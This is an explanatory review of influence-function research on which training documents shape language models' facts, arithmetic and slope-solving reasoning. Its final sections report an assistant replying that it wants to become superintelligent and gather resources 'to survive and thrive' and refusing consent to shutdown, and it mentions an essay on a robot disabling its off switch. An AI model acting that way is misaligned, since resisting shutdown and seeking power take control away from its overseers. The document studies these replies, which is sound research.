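Even with batching, a pass over the whole corpus would take too much compute, so both teams drew samples. Grosse and colleagues used their keyword filter to decide how many documents to scan. They estimated how large a random sample would have to be to contain ten documents with scores at least as high as the filter's top ten. For most queries this was about 5 million documents, and they scanned at least 10 million, or roughly 5 billion tokens. Ruis and colleagues scanned 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens. They took six examples from each training batch so that the sample would match the mix of the training data and the order in which the model saw it.

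If the corpus had one trillion tokens, the samples would cover only about 0.5% and 0.25% of it. At 0.5%, each document in the top ten would represent roughly 200 documents in the corpus with similar scores, so the most influential document is probably missing from the ranking. The sample should still show which common kinds of text are influential.

Rare kinds of text are a bigger problem because a sample can miss them entirely. If the trillion-token corpus contained only 50 documents of some kind, a 0.25% sample would have an 88% chance of missing them all. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their models might rely on such rare documents for reasoning, which would reverse their conclusion. They think this is unlikely for something as basic as subtracting and multiplying small numbers.

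### What a score means

Scores are in nats, so a score of 1 multiplies the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7, and a score of 0.1 makes it about 11% more probable. In the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no document scored above 1 for any of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted. A score of 0.1 would be only about 0.2% of the 42 nats in the earlier 60-token example. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned these completions from many documents together.

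Scores from different models are hard to compare. Grosse and colleagues print leading documents and their scores for the smallest and largest models on seven queries, and the smallest model's document scores higher every time. For a comic answer about Canada's prime minister, the smallest model's document scored 2.57 and the largest model's scored 0.096. The smallest model's document was only a passage about the band Nickelback, which the answer also mentions, so a high score in a small model can come from a few matching words.

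Scores are also hard to compare between queries, because a long completion has more log-probability to change than a short one. Ruis and colleagues therefore divided each score by the completion's information content in nats. If a document scores 0.04 for both a factual answer of 10 nats and a worked solution of 40 nats, its influence per nat is 0.004 for the answer and 0.001 for the solution. The division does not change the order of documents within each query.

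Dividing each document's score by the size (the norm) of its gradient does change that order. Some documents have large gradients because they are long or unusual, which can give them high scores for many unrelated queries. Suppose document A has a score of 0.06 and a gradient of size 30, while document B has a score of 0.02 and a gradient of size 5. After the division, A scores 0.002 and B scores 0.004, so B ranks higher. The result measures how specifically the document affects this query, and no longer estimates the effect of adding one copy. Ruis and colleagues used this version when they read the top documents, but not when they compared the amounts of influence.

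Grosse and colleagues removed noise differently. They noticed that documents whose influence came from just a few tokens often looked irrelevant, so they measured the concentration with the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert a \rVert_2}{\lVert a \rVert_1} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}}{\sum_t |a_t|}$$

where $a_t$ is the influence of token t. The ratio is 1 if a single token has all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens share it equally, 0.58 for three, and 0.04 if all 512 tokens have equal shares. The team treated documents with a ratio above 2/3 as spurious and usually left them out of the examples they printed. They don't know whether these documents are errors of the method or real but strange influences, so their printed examples look somewhat cleaner than the raw rankings.

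They also hired crowdworkers to describe the top documents for seven queries, including those the filter would remove. The workers found most of the documents relevant, but the results varied by query. For "The first President of the United States was George Washington", only two of the six top documents for the largest model stated the fact. The top-ranked document was about the television series *Doctor Who* and scored just 0.014. When even the top scores are this low, noise can easily determine the order.

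### Which words and layers a score comes from

An influence score can be split into parts because EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and a document's gradient is a sum over its tokens:

$$I_f(z_m) \approx -\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} \nabla f_\ell^\top\, (G_\ell + \lambda_\ell I)^{-1}\, \nabla L_{\ell,t}$$

Here $\nabla f_\ell$ is the part of the query's gradient from layer $\ell$, and $\nabla L_{\ell,t}$ is the part of the document's gradient from layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Summing the terms for one token shows roughly which passage of the document matters, and summing the terms for one layer shows where in the network the influence acts.

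The token scores are easy to misread. The model learns to predict "George" while processing the word before it, so in "President George Washington" the high score falls on "President". Each token's gradient also carries information from the rest of the document. For the query "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", the scores highlighted "of" in the top document. Grosse and colleagues then tried estimating the effect of erasing a token, either from the text the model reads, which highlighted "water", or from the text it has to predict, which highlighted "hydrogen". They could learn little from the sign of an individual token's score.

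To compare layers, the team took 50 queries and the top 500 documents for each. Averaged over all of them, the influence was spread almost evenly from the lowest layers, which first process the text, to the highest, which produce the prediction. Individual kinds of query had clear patterns in the 52-billion-parameter model:

| Kind of query | Where most of the influence acts |
|---|---|
| Simple facts and memorized quotations | Upper layers |
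| Mathematics, programming and translation | Middle layers |
| Role-play, such as an assistant describing dangerous goals | Middle layers, with some in the lower and upper layers |

The smallest model had roughly similar patterns for facts and quotations, but no clear pattern for mathematics or programming.

A further test suggests what the different layers contribute. It uses the "superintelligent" query, in which a user asks the assistant about its goals and it answers that it wants to become superintelligent and gather resources "in order to survive and thrive". Grosse and colleagues took the 10,000 documents with the highest overall scores for this query and reranked them using only a third of the layers at a time.

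With only the upper layers, the top document was a business text about companies that learn fast enough to "survive and thrive". With only the lower layers, it was an article about fake videos that contained the word "superintelligent". With only the middle layers, it was an essay arguing that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off. The middle layers' top document shared the query's idea, while the other two mostly shared its words. A factual query about measuring inflation, whose answer was the Consumer Price Index, gave a similar result. The top documents for the upper and lower layers named the index, while the one for the middle layers discussed several economic indicators without naming it.

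These are single documents from two queries, so they illustrate a pattern without proving it. They suggest that computing influence from the last layer alone, a common shortcut in earlier research, would probably miss much of the influence that depends on meaning.

### How influence is spread across documents

A few documents have much higher scores than the rest. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of documents accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues suspect that these figures understate the concentration, because many low scores may be random noise. That noise would cancel out if positive and negative scores were added together, but counting only the positive ones inflates the total.

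The highest scores approximately follow a power law: the share of documents above a given score falls by the same factor each time the score doubles. For each query, Grosse and colleagues fitted this curve to the top 500 of about 5 million documents. A statistical test rejected the power law for two of the eight queries, but not for the one in which the model refuses to be shut down. Ruis and colleagues also found a power law at the top of their rankings.

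The power law can be used to estimate how much higher the top score would be in a larger sample. Grosse and colleagues write the share of documents with a score above x as

$$S(x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

where $x_{\min}$ is the score at which the tail begins. In a sample of n documents from the tail, the top score is around the value of x where $n \cdot S(x) = 1$, so it grows in proportion to $n^{1/\alpha}$. For the shutdown query, α is 2.28. A scan ten times as large should therefore raise the expected top score by a factor of $10^{1/2.28}$, or about 2.7.

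But the paper is ambiguous about what α means. It also states that the shutdown query's scores have an infinite standard deviation, which contradicts the formula above, since that gives a finite standard deviation for any α above 2. The statement would be true if α were the exponent of the probability density, which describes how common scores near x are. The exponent in $S(x)$ would then be α − 1, or 1.28, and a tenfold larger scan would raise the top score by a factor of $10^{1/1.28}$, or about 6.

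The difference grows with the size of the search. A trillion-token corpus would contain nearly 200 times as many documents as the scan of 10 million. The top score in the full corpus would be about 10 times as high under the first reading and about 60 times as high under the second. If the best document in the sample scored 0.05, the best in the corpus would score about 0.5 under the first reading and about 3 under the second. An effect of 3 nats would be a small part of a 42-nat answer, but it would make the answer 20 times as probable. Both estimates assume that the power law continues far beyond the scores used to fit it, which nobody has checked.

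### Searching a whole corpus with compressed gradients

Chang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a public collection of English web text, and searched all 365 million passages in C4, about 160 billion tokens, rather than a sample. Their TrackStar method compresses the documents' gradients as well as the queries', reducing each to 65,536 numbers, which is small enough to store. The full index takes up 87 terabytes. Building it requires one pass through the corpus, but after that, a new query requires only computing its gradient and comparing it with the index.

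TrackStar first computes a compressed gradient g for every passage and query, and then compares their directions:

$$g = R^{-1/2} P\, \frac{\nabla L}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{g_m \cdot g_q}{\lVert g_m \rVert\, \lVert g_q \rVert}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$ scales down the gradient entries that are usually large. $P$ is a random projection, which replaces a gradient's billions of numbers with far fewer random combinations of them while roughly preserving how similar two gradients are. $R$ is a simplified curvature correction. Chang and colleagues estimate it partly from the test questions, so it also scales down whatever those questions have in common, such as their wording. The method then scales both gradients to length 1, so the score lies between −1 and 1. It measures similarity of direction and can't be read in nats.

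Grosse and colleagues had doubted that gradients could be compressed this far, because the curvature correction makes most directions about equally important. TrackStar does lose some information. For the 8-billion-parameter model, results were still improving at 65,536 numbers, but the team lacked the memory to go further. Even so, the method found passages that measurably affected the model's answers.

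Scaling the gradients to length 1 made the largest difference. The table adds two simpler versions of the method to the earlier comparison with keyword search, using the same prompts and the same test of one extra training step.

| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gradients without scaling to length 1 or $R$ | 1.5% | 0.04% |
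| Gradients scaled to length 1, without $R$ | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Without the scaling, long and irrelevant passages often ranked highest. The comparison supports Ruis and colleagues' decision to divide by gradient size before reading their top documents, but it doesn't show how much scaling would improve EK-FAC rankings, which use a different curvature correction.

The size of the search also affects how well a method seems to work. Chang and colleagues tested how well TRAK, an older gradient method, could find a correct sentence for each question. They used the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. TRAK did fairly well with about 300 candidates per question, scoring 0.401, but scored 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia.

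Any good passages that TrackStar misses can explain at most part of the gap between stating a fact and influencing the answer. Chang and colleagues had labels showing which Wikipedia sentences stated each fact. Training on the sentences that stated the fact raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.52% on average, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose.

Some of the top passages share only a pattern or a name with the fact in the prompt. For the prompt that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage explained that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. For the prompt that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor who shares his first name and writes about Ethiopia. The model may have learned nothing about Shumye and predicted the city from his name. At least part of the answer appeared in 62% of the top passages, which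 could make the model more likely to produce those words whatever the question.

The difference shrinks as models improve. TrackStar's top-ranked passages stated the fact more often for larger models and for models trained on more text. For facts that appeared between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus, close to 40% of the 8-billion-parameter model's top passages stated the fact.

The share fell again for facts that appeared more than 10,000 times. Some of the prompts for these facts were badly formed, such as one asking which country "City" is in. Chang and colleagues also suggest that the model learned very common facts early in training. By the end, it predicts them so well that another passage stating them produces almost no gradient, so other text can rank higher.

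## Mathematical reasoning: documents that show a procedure

Ruis and colleagues tested whether a model's worked solutions depend on text that contains the same sums or on text that shows how to solve such problems with other numbers. Grosse and colleagues had looked at a few mathematical and programming queries the year before.

### Two early examples

One of Grosse and colleagues' queries was a school word problem about how many clips Natalia sells altogether if she sells 48 in April and half as many in May. The assistant wrote the total as A + A/2, where A is the April number, and got 48 + 24 = 72. For the 810-million-parameter model, the team skipped the first five documents, which only repeated tokens such as "add". The next was a legal text about the clips that should have stopped an elevator from falling. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top document solved a trigonometry problem.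 The second explained why people's friends have more friends than they do, by counting the friends of four girls and dividing 18 by 8.

The other query was code for binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part that could still contain it. The team had replaced the variable names with single letters, so only the structure showed what the code did. One of the most influential documents for the smallest model just repeated the letters A, B and C. The top three for the largest model included a binary search written in another programming language, with ordinary variable names.

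In both cases, the small model's document shares tokens with the query, while the large model's document shares a method. But the passage about the four girls also shares the word "friends" with the clips problem, and Grosse and colleagues chose the binary search document from the ranking because it was interesting. To show that a model uses a method, researchers would need many problems of the same type, along with similar-looking questions that don't need the method.

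### The questions and their controls

Ruis and colleagues gave each of their two models 100 queries: 40 reasoning problems, 40 factual questions and 20 controls. Both models had the same pretraining data. To choose the reasoning tasks, the researchers tested each model on 100 problems of each type and kept the types it solved at least 80% of the time.

| Task | Example | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step arithmetic | (7 − 4) × 7 | 7 billion parameters |
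| Slope of a line through two points | (94, 62) and (95, 19) | both, with the same problems |
| Linear equation | 5x + 21 = 91 | 35 billion parameters |

Each model had 20 problems from each of its two tasks. No problem had a fractional answer, and all the equations had positive solutions, because the larger model could not otherwise reach 80% accuracy.

The slope problem in the table shows what the scores had to explain. The prompt asks for the slope and tells the model to think step by step. The 35-billion-parameter model first writes that the slope is the change in y divided by the change in x. It then repeats the two points and puts them into the formula:

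$$\frac{19 - 62}{95 - 94} = \frac{-43}{1} = -43$$

The model's solution ends by stating the answer. The influence score covers the whole solution, even if the reasoning is unsound. In one solution, the smaller model found the ratio 1/−1, then added a step described as multiplying by −1. It gave the slope as −1, which was correct only because it had not done the multiplication.

The factual questions ranged from the height of the tallest mountain to the year the Beinecke Library opened. Each model answered half of its 40 questions correctly, and 16 of the questions were the same for both models.

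Half of the controls imitated the reasoning problems and half imitated the factual questions, but each prompt already contained the answer. One has the statement that a line has a slope of −22, followed by a question about the slope and an instruction to think step by step. Another has the height of a mountain on an invented planet called Zog, followed by a question about that height. If a pattern in the scores came only from words such as "slope", the controls should show it too.

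### Documents that help with one slope problem tend to help with others

Each query produces a list of 5 million influence scores, one per document. Ruis and colleagues compared pairs of lists using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two lists rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. If the model retrieves particular calculations, problems with different numbers should have nearly unrelated lists. A page that contains 19 − 62 = −43 would help with the slope problem above, but not with the line through (90, 20) and (94, 64). A page that explains how to divide the change in y by the change in x should help with both.

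For the smaller model, the average correlation between two slope problems was 0.32, compared with 0.06 between two factual questions. For the larger model, it was 0.16 between two linear equations and 0.03 between two factual questions. Within a reasoning task, every correlation the paper counts as significant has a p-value below 4 × 10⁻⁸. But with 5 million documents, a correlation of only 0.0025 would have a p-value that low, so the size of a correlation matters much more than its significance. At a correlation of 0.32, the scores for one problem account for about 10% of the variation in the scores for another.

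Ruis and colleagues also compared the correlations between queries in the same group with the highest correlation between any query in that group and a query outside it. For the larger model's slope problems, the highest correlation with an outside query was 0.30.

| Group of queries | Model | Pairs above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 of 190 |
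| Two-step arithmetic | 7 billion | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 of 190 |
| Facts | 7 billion | 5 of 780 |
| Facts | 35 billion | 0 of 780 |

The result for linear equations is weak, and Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarities explain most of those correlations. They note that this was also the task the larger model did less reliably.

The controls show that shared words in the prompt are not enough to explain the results for the other tasks. The query that states a slope of −22 has the same topic and instruction as the real slope problems, but its scores had an average correlation of only 0.05 with theirs.

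The controls are less informative about the format of the answer. Two of the larger model's slope solutions, identical except for the numbers, had a correlation of 0.89. Both contained the formula, the two points, a sentence introducing the substitution and a closing sentence, and none of the controls contained this whole sequence. A document that made this wording more probable would help with both solutions even if it didn't help with the subtraction. In another pair, from the smaller model, the steps and the answer were the same but one solution had fewer line breaks, and the correlation was 0.55. Ruis and colleagues accept that formatting causes part of the effect, but argue that it can't cause all of it because two controls with very different completions still had a correlation of 0.35. Neither of those controls required reasoning, though, so this mainly shows that something other than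 format or procedure can also produce a correlation of that size.

A stricter control would change only the wording or remove only the calculation. This would be especially useful because the numbers in a solution seemed to barely affect the correlations. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the attention layers, which the influence scores leave out, may determine the numbers. The correlations could therefore reflect how the model learned to set out a slope calculation more than how it learned to carry one out.

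### Answers seldom appear among the top documents

In a second test, Ruis and colleagues searched for the answer to each query in its 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01% of the sample. They used keywords and Command R+, a larger Cohere model, to find candidates, then checked these by hand. For reasoning problems, they also counted an answer if its steps were in separate documents.

| Queries with the answer in the top 500 | 7 billion | 35 billion |
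|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning problems | 7.4% | 0% |

The 7.4% is two problems, and the steps for each appeared in separate documents. Two out of 40 would be 5%, so the percentage seems to be based on a smaller total. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains why the search found fewer of their answers.

The low figures for reasoning would mean little if the sample didn't contain the answers, so Ruis and colleagues also searched a random part of it. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, they found documents outside the top 500 that contained the answer to a step. One of these contained 4 + 5 = 9, which the model needed for (5 + 4) × 2, and ranked 2,140th for that problem. For slopes and linear equations, they found only three such steps. The test is therefore informative for small-number arithmetic, where the answers were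 available and mostly ranked below the top 500. It is much less informative for slopes, because few documents in the sample are likely to contain a sum like 19 − 62.

Even for arithmetic, documents that contain the right sums rank higher than expected by chance. For the smaller model, the researchers found 43 documents with the answer to a reasoning step, and nine were in the top 0.02% of the ranking. They had already found four of the nine by searching the top 500. Excluding those four leaves five of 39, which is still far more than the one in 5,000 expected for random documents.

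This could mean that the model partly retrieves sums, but pages that contain the right sum often also teach arithmetic. The second-ranked document for (5 − 3) × 12 is a set of worked exercises on the order of operations. One exercise includes the step 5 − 3 = 2, so the page contains part of the answer. But the page is also in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic problems, most of which use other numbers. A trivia page that gives the height of Mount Everest is in the top ten for 4 of 40 factual questions, including the one about Everest's height and one about the largest ocean, which the page also names. The exercises seem to rank high mainly because of the method they show, and the trivia page because of its facts.

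### Formulas and code for the slope

The clearest examples of procedural knowledge come from the slope problems. Ruis and colleagues read the top 100 documents for each of the 20 problems and looked for formulas or code that calculate a slope from two points. They found at least one such document for 16 problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. The same documents came up repeatedly, so 7 with code and 13 with equations accounted for all the cases.

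One of the influential documents contains a JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line. Its central lines are:

```javascript
function eqOfLine(x1, y1, x2, y2) {
  // ...
  const m = (y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1);
  const b = y1 - m * x1;
  // ...
}
```

Here m is the slope and b is the height where the line crosses the y-axis. For the points (94, 62) and (95, 19), the function would give m = −43 and b = 4,104. The function contains neither number, only the operations and their order. Another influential document is a multiple-choice question about the slope of a line through two points, with the same letters and no numbers. Retrieving stored answers can't explain why such documents help.

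The documents for linear equations show less of a procedure. Command R+ labeled the top 500 documents for each problem. Its most common label, applied 13,434 times, was for mathematics that contains linear equations without solving them. It applied the label for mathematics that solves a linear equation for a variable only 2,415 times. The labels are rough, and the researchers discarded one, "reasoning traces", because Command R+ applied it to almost everything. But the labels are consistent with the weak correlations between the equation problems.

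The influential documents also come from different sources for facts and for reasoning. For factual questions, Wikipedia and a collection of mathematics and trivia supplied far more of the top documents than their share of the training data would predict. For reasoning, the most overrepresented source was StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions. It appeared about ten times as often as expected in the upper part of the rankings, and 50 to 62 times as often among the top 50 documents. Other sources of code appeared about twice as often as expected further down the rankings.

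Code was equally prominent among the documents that most reduced the probability of the model's solutions. The study therefore shows that code strongly affects these solutions, but not that adding more code would help. Code was also overrepresented for the controls, which look like reasoning problems but require no calculation, so part of its influence may come from something more general, such as numbered steps or precise notation. Ruis and colleagues do not identify which properties of code matter.

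### Weaker influence, but steeper rankings

If a model learned a procedure from many documents, each document should have only a small influence. Ruis and colleagues summed the positive influence in successive portions of each ranking and divided it by the completion's information content in nats. The totals were usually lower for reasoning than for facts, and they varied less between problems. Both differences were larger in the bigger model.

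The researchers attribute the variation to chance in the sampling. A sample may miss the few pages about the Beinecke Library, but almost any large sample will include pages about slopes. The researchers take the lower totals as a sign that the models depend less on each document when they reason.

The controls complicate this explanation. A question about planet Zog requires no stored fact, because the prompt supplies the answer, yet documents also influenced the controls more strongly and more variably than the reasoning problems. Length may partly explain the low influence on reasoning. Influence per nat is an average over the whole completion, and a worked solution is much longer than a typical factual answer, so a document that strongly affects one phrase changes the average less.

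The shape of the rankings also went against expectations. With a general procedure, influence should be spread widely, so scores should fall slowly from the top of the ranking. In fact they fell slightly faster for reasoning. For correct answers from the larger model, the scores were roughly proportional to

$$\text{rank}^{-0.36} \ \text{for reasoning} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{rank}^{-0.32} \ \text{for facts.}$$

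The 500th document would then have about 11% of the top document's score for reasoning and 14% for facts.

Ruis and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a model has to see a fact many times to memorize it, which spreads the influence on a factual answer over many repetitions. The other is noise. For the slope problem with the steepest ranking, the top document was a table of times for a 1946 lunar eclipse, which has no apparent connection with slopes. But noise should affect factual questions too, so it doesn't easily explain a difference between the two groups. The difference is small, and the evidence for procedures would be stronger if it had gone the other way.

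### Could the decisive documents be missing?

The most serious objection to the study is still that the sample may have missed rare documents that contain the exact calculations, and the models might depend on those documents.

Ruis and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this, besides the simplicity of the arithmetic. First, the top documents are clearly relevant to the problems, and many answers to reasoning steps were in the sample but did not rank high. Second, the scores for problems of the same type are correlated. Third, the controls look similar to the problems but do not show the same results.

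The first reason is convincing for two-step arithmetic, where the sample contained many of the sums, but weaker for slopes. A calculation that occurs in 100 documents of a trillion-token corpus would have a 78% chance of being absent from the sample, so its absence from the top 500 proves little. The correlations are also inconclusive. They show that the sampled documents affect many slope problems in a similar way, but an unsampled document could still have a large effect on just one problem. However, there are thousands of possible subtractions with two-digit numbers. A model that retrieved them all would need to have memorized each one, and this would still not explain the formulas and code.

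The choice of tasks also limits the findings. All three are school exercises that the models could already do well, and a model is most likely to have a reliable procedure for tasks like these. The results don't show what a model does with a problem it usually gets wrong, or with reasoning outside mathematics. Ruis and colleagues expect that a model would retrieve the solution to a test problem that appears often enough in its training data.

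The two models also produced very different rankings. Across the 36 prompts given to both, the average correlation between the smaller model's scores and the larger model's was 0.02, and for the slope problems alone it was 0.03. Even when both models gave identical answers to a question about the capital of Belgium, the correlation was only 0.19. This makes it hard to name particular documents as the source of an ability. The findings about kinds of documents are more dependable, since formulas and code for slopes ranked high for both models.

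Sindlinger and colleagues object that studies of this type don't verify whether high-scoring documents have the property that matters. A page about slopes might score high because of something that often appears with slopes, such as fractions or a list of steps. Ruis and colleagues ran removal tests, but on fine-tuning data and other tasks. Several later experiments changed the training data to test what procedural text contributes.

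### Removing worked solutions

The closest of these experiments to the two-step arithmetic problems used much smaller models. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web and half was synthetic arithmetic, divided equally among four formats:

- Worked examples set out a problem and its steps in the same layout as the test.
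- Verbal procedures described such steps in ordinary sentences.
- Code traces wrote them as a series of assignments, such as x = 17 followed by x = x * 2.
- Primitive facts gave single sums, such as 88 × 2 = 176.

Some training problems required multiplying and then adding, but none required adding and then multiplying. The test had 200 problems in that missing order, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the sum by 3. The larger model solved all 200 after a third of its training, so it had not simply stored solutions to problems of that form.

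Lee and colleagues then went back to a point in training when this model solved only 17 of the 200 problems, and continued training with one format removed. In a comparison run, they instead removed the same amount of randomly chosen text.

| Text removed | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random text | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 126 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 |

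The single sums mattered much less than the worked examples, as the procedural account predicts. But the code and the ordinary sentences also showed every step, and removing either had almost no effect. Only the documents in the test's format were indispensable. Lee and colleagues note that a model can learn both the arithmetic and the layout of the answer from worked examples, and the experiment can't separate the two. The correlations between slope problems have the same ambiguity.

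Code had a clearer effect when the model trained on it before learning arithmetic. In a separate experiment with the smaller model, Lee and colleagues trained one version on code and another on web text, with no arithmetic in either dataset, and then briefly trained both on the same arithmetic. The version that began with code solved 130 of the 200 problems, and the other solved 26. Code may therefore prepare a model to learn arithmetic, even if code traces add little once the model is learning from worked examples.

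The experiment also helps explain why code appeared at both ends of the rankings from Command R. Worked examples and primitive facts were each more than twice as common as expected among both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of text blocks. A kind of text can be essential overall even if many individual pieces of it harm the model at a given moment. The pattern for each format held across training runs with different random seeds, but the rankings of individual blocks did not. This matches the contrast between the two Command R models, although those also differed in size.

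### Learning a procedure from its source code

The JavaScript slope function describes a calculation without carrying it out on any numbers. A model may not be able to learn to calculate from such a text, since predicting the next token of a program only requires knowing how programs are written. Cook, Sapora and colleagues, including Ruis, directly tested whether models can do so in *Programming by Backprop* (2025).

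They generated short Python functions that combine arithmetic with loops and conditions, and gave them invented names so that no model could already have learned them. In the first stage of fine-tuning, the models were trained on the source code of 100 functions and examples of their outputs. In the second stage, they were trained only on the source code of 100 new functions. In the test, a model received the name of a new function and an input, and had to give the result.

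After both stages, Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, was right 37% of the time on average. Either stage alone gave low or negligible accuracy. Source code can therefore teach a model to carry out a procedure, but in this experiment the model also had to learn from other functions how code relates to results. Pretraining data contain many programs alongside their outputs, so a base model could plausibly learn that relationship during pretraining, though the experiment only covers fine-tuning.

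In the second stage, a single piece of source code was about as effective as up to 100 worked examples of the same function. This comparison doesn't count the first stage of training, which both groups of models went through. Source code was also more effective than an equivalent description in English, though the gap was smaller for larger models. This is consistent with code's high place in the influence rankings, but Cook and colleagues suggest that the models may simply have had more practice at reasoning from code.

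In another test, Cook and colleagues taught GPT-4o invented ciphers, which encode a message by shifting its letters along the alphabet. When the training examples mostly used a few common shifts, the model did worse on the others. When it learned from the ciphers' source code, its accuracy depended much less on the shift. A mixture of code and examples worked best. But the models were less reliable at running a function from memory than when the prompt contained its source code.

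Similarly, *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports that models form reusable internal components when different sources of training data share the same mechanism. Fine-tuning on invented algorithms in Python alone also improved performance in other programming languages. If a model represents an algorithm separately from the language it is written in, training on a JavaScript function could help it solve a slope problem in English, although the study did not test this.

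### Structure without meaning

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) studied a more extreme case, text that has structure but no meaning. Their "procedural data" are sequences that a simple algorithm generates, such as "3 1 2" followed by its sorted version "1 2 3", or long strings of correctly nested brackets. These sequences differ from the procedural knowledge in web documents because they neither explain a method nor solve a problem a person would pose.

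The team trained models on such sequences first and on ordinary text afterward. A first stage of only about 2 million tokens, or 0.1% to 0.3% of the ordinary data, was enough to improve the results. With a suitable first stage, models reached the same loss with 55% of the usual amount of web text, 67% of the usual code or 86% of the usual mathematics. The benefit persisted in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. In small models, it disappeared when the team shuffled the tokens within each sequence, which shows that the models had learned something from the sequences' structure.

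This supports the idea that a model can learn a general way of processing text separately from any facts, but it doesn't show that web pages with worked solutions have the same effect. It also raises two problems for influence scores. The first is that these sequences help by preparing the model for later training, so a score computed from the finished model may not reflect their early contribution.

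The second problem is that both main influence studies score documents through the MLP weights alone. If the skills behind mathematical procedures are largely in the attention layers, those studies could miss much of what procedural text contributes. Jiang and colleagues transferred either the attention layers or the MLP layers from the first stage and reset the rest to random values. Transferring the attention layers helped most for pure code, while transferring the MLP layers helped most for ordinary language. In one test, small models had to find a value in a long list. Their accuracy was 11% without the first stage and 89% with only the attention layers from a model trained to remove duplicates.

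### Models that reason at length

Command R's solutions take a few lines, whereas newer reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, try several approaches and check their work. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) studied the fine-tuning data for such a model in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 long solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, then used EK-FAC influence functions to estimate each solution's effect on the average log-probability of 100 correct answers.

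As with Command R, code had a positive influence on mathematics, and mathematics on code. Difficult problems of both kinds were the most useful for mathematics, while easy programming tasks were the most useful for programming. High influence scores alone don't guarantee that more of the same data would improve the model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the data that has affected a model most so far may not be the best data to train it on next.

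Kou and colleagues therefore built a new dataset of the same size, with harder mathematics and easier programming, and repeated the fine-tuning. They also tried easier mathematics with harder programming.

| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0% | 6.7% | 77.2% | 33.8% |
| Harder mathematics, easier code | 20.0% | 16.7% | 78.2% | 35.3% |
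| Easier mathematics, harder code | 13.0% | 10.0% | 76.4% | 30.0% |

The first three tests are mathematical, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The new mixture did best on all four. But the AIME, an American high-school competition, has only 30 problems a year, so doubling the score from 10% to 20% means solving three more. The opposite mixture also beat the original data on both AIME tests, which the influence scores would not predict. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the gains from the new mixture were smaller on AIME 2024 and close to zero on MATH500 and LiveCodeBench.

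A second retraining experiment bears more directly on procedure. Many of the long solutions go on to explore other approaches after reaching the correct answer. The influence scores suggested that this exploration was useful, although other researchers had regarded it as wasted effort. When Kou and colleagues cut these passages from the training data, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH500 and from 33.8% to 32.0% on LiveCodeBench. The shortened solutions still contained the correct answers, so the model had benefited from how the longer ones approached the problem.

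## Statements about shutdown, survival and goals: documents that share a theme

For a slope problem, a reader can check whether an influential document contains the correct answer or the standard method. An assistant's statement that it wants to go on living has neither, so Grosse and colleagues compared the subject of each influential document with the subject of the reply. This comparison relies much more on the reader's judgment.

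"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" examines several conversations in which an early Anthropic assistant wrote about itself or about what an AI should do. In three of them, the assistant seemed to play a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want. In a fourth, it rejected a plan that would have made it slightly less safe. The researchers computed the influence scores with base models smaller than the fine-tuned assistant that wrote the replies.

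### The refusal of shutdown

When the assistant refused its consent, it added that it understood its existence depended on the experiment but still did not want to stop.

For the 810-million-parameter model, the top ten documents have almost nothing to do with machines, death or consent. The first is a history of the Anglican Church in America after the Revolution, in which congregations had grown used to "existing under their own authority". The second is a news article about an Israeli government that, in the writer's view, has "no right to continue existing". Lower-ranked documents include a passage about jobs that must find new niches to survive, an article about arsenic in Bangladesh's groundwater, and a page of spam comments advertising cannabis oil. The documents and the reply share phrases such as "continue existing", "as long as" and "I understand", and most of the documents' influence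 falls on those words.

The top document for the 52-billion-parameter model is a passage from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. The computer Hal is counting down to the firing of the ship's engines, and the crew is about to leave it behind. Hal says it enjoys working with people and asks why they can't stay. A crew member, with his hand near a cutoff switch, thinks Hal is lonely. In a talk about the study, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) pointed out that Hal isn't trying to prevent a shutdown here. The passage resembles the reply because both present a computer with humanlike feelings and use the words "I enjoy".

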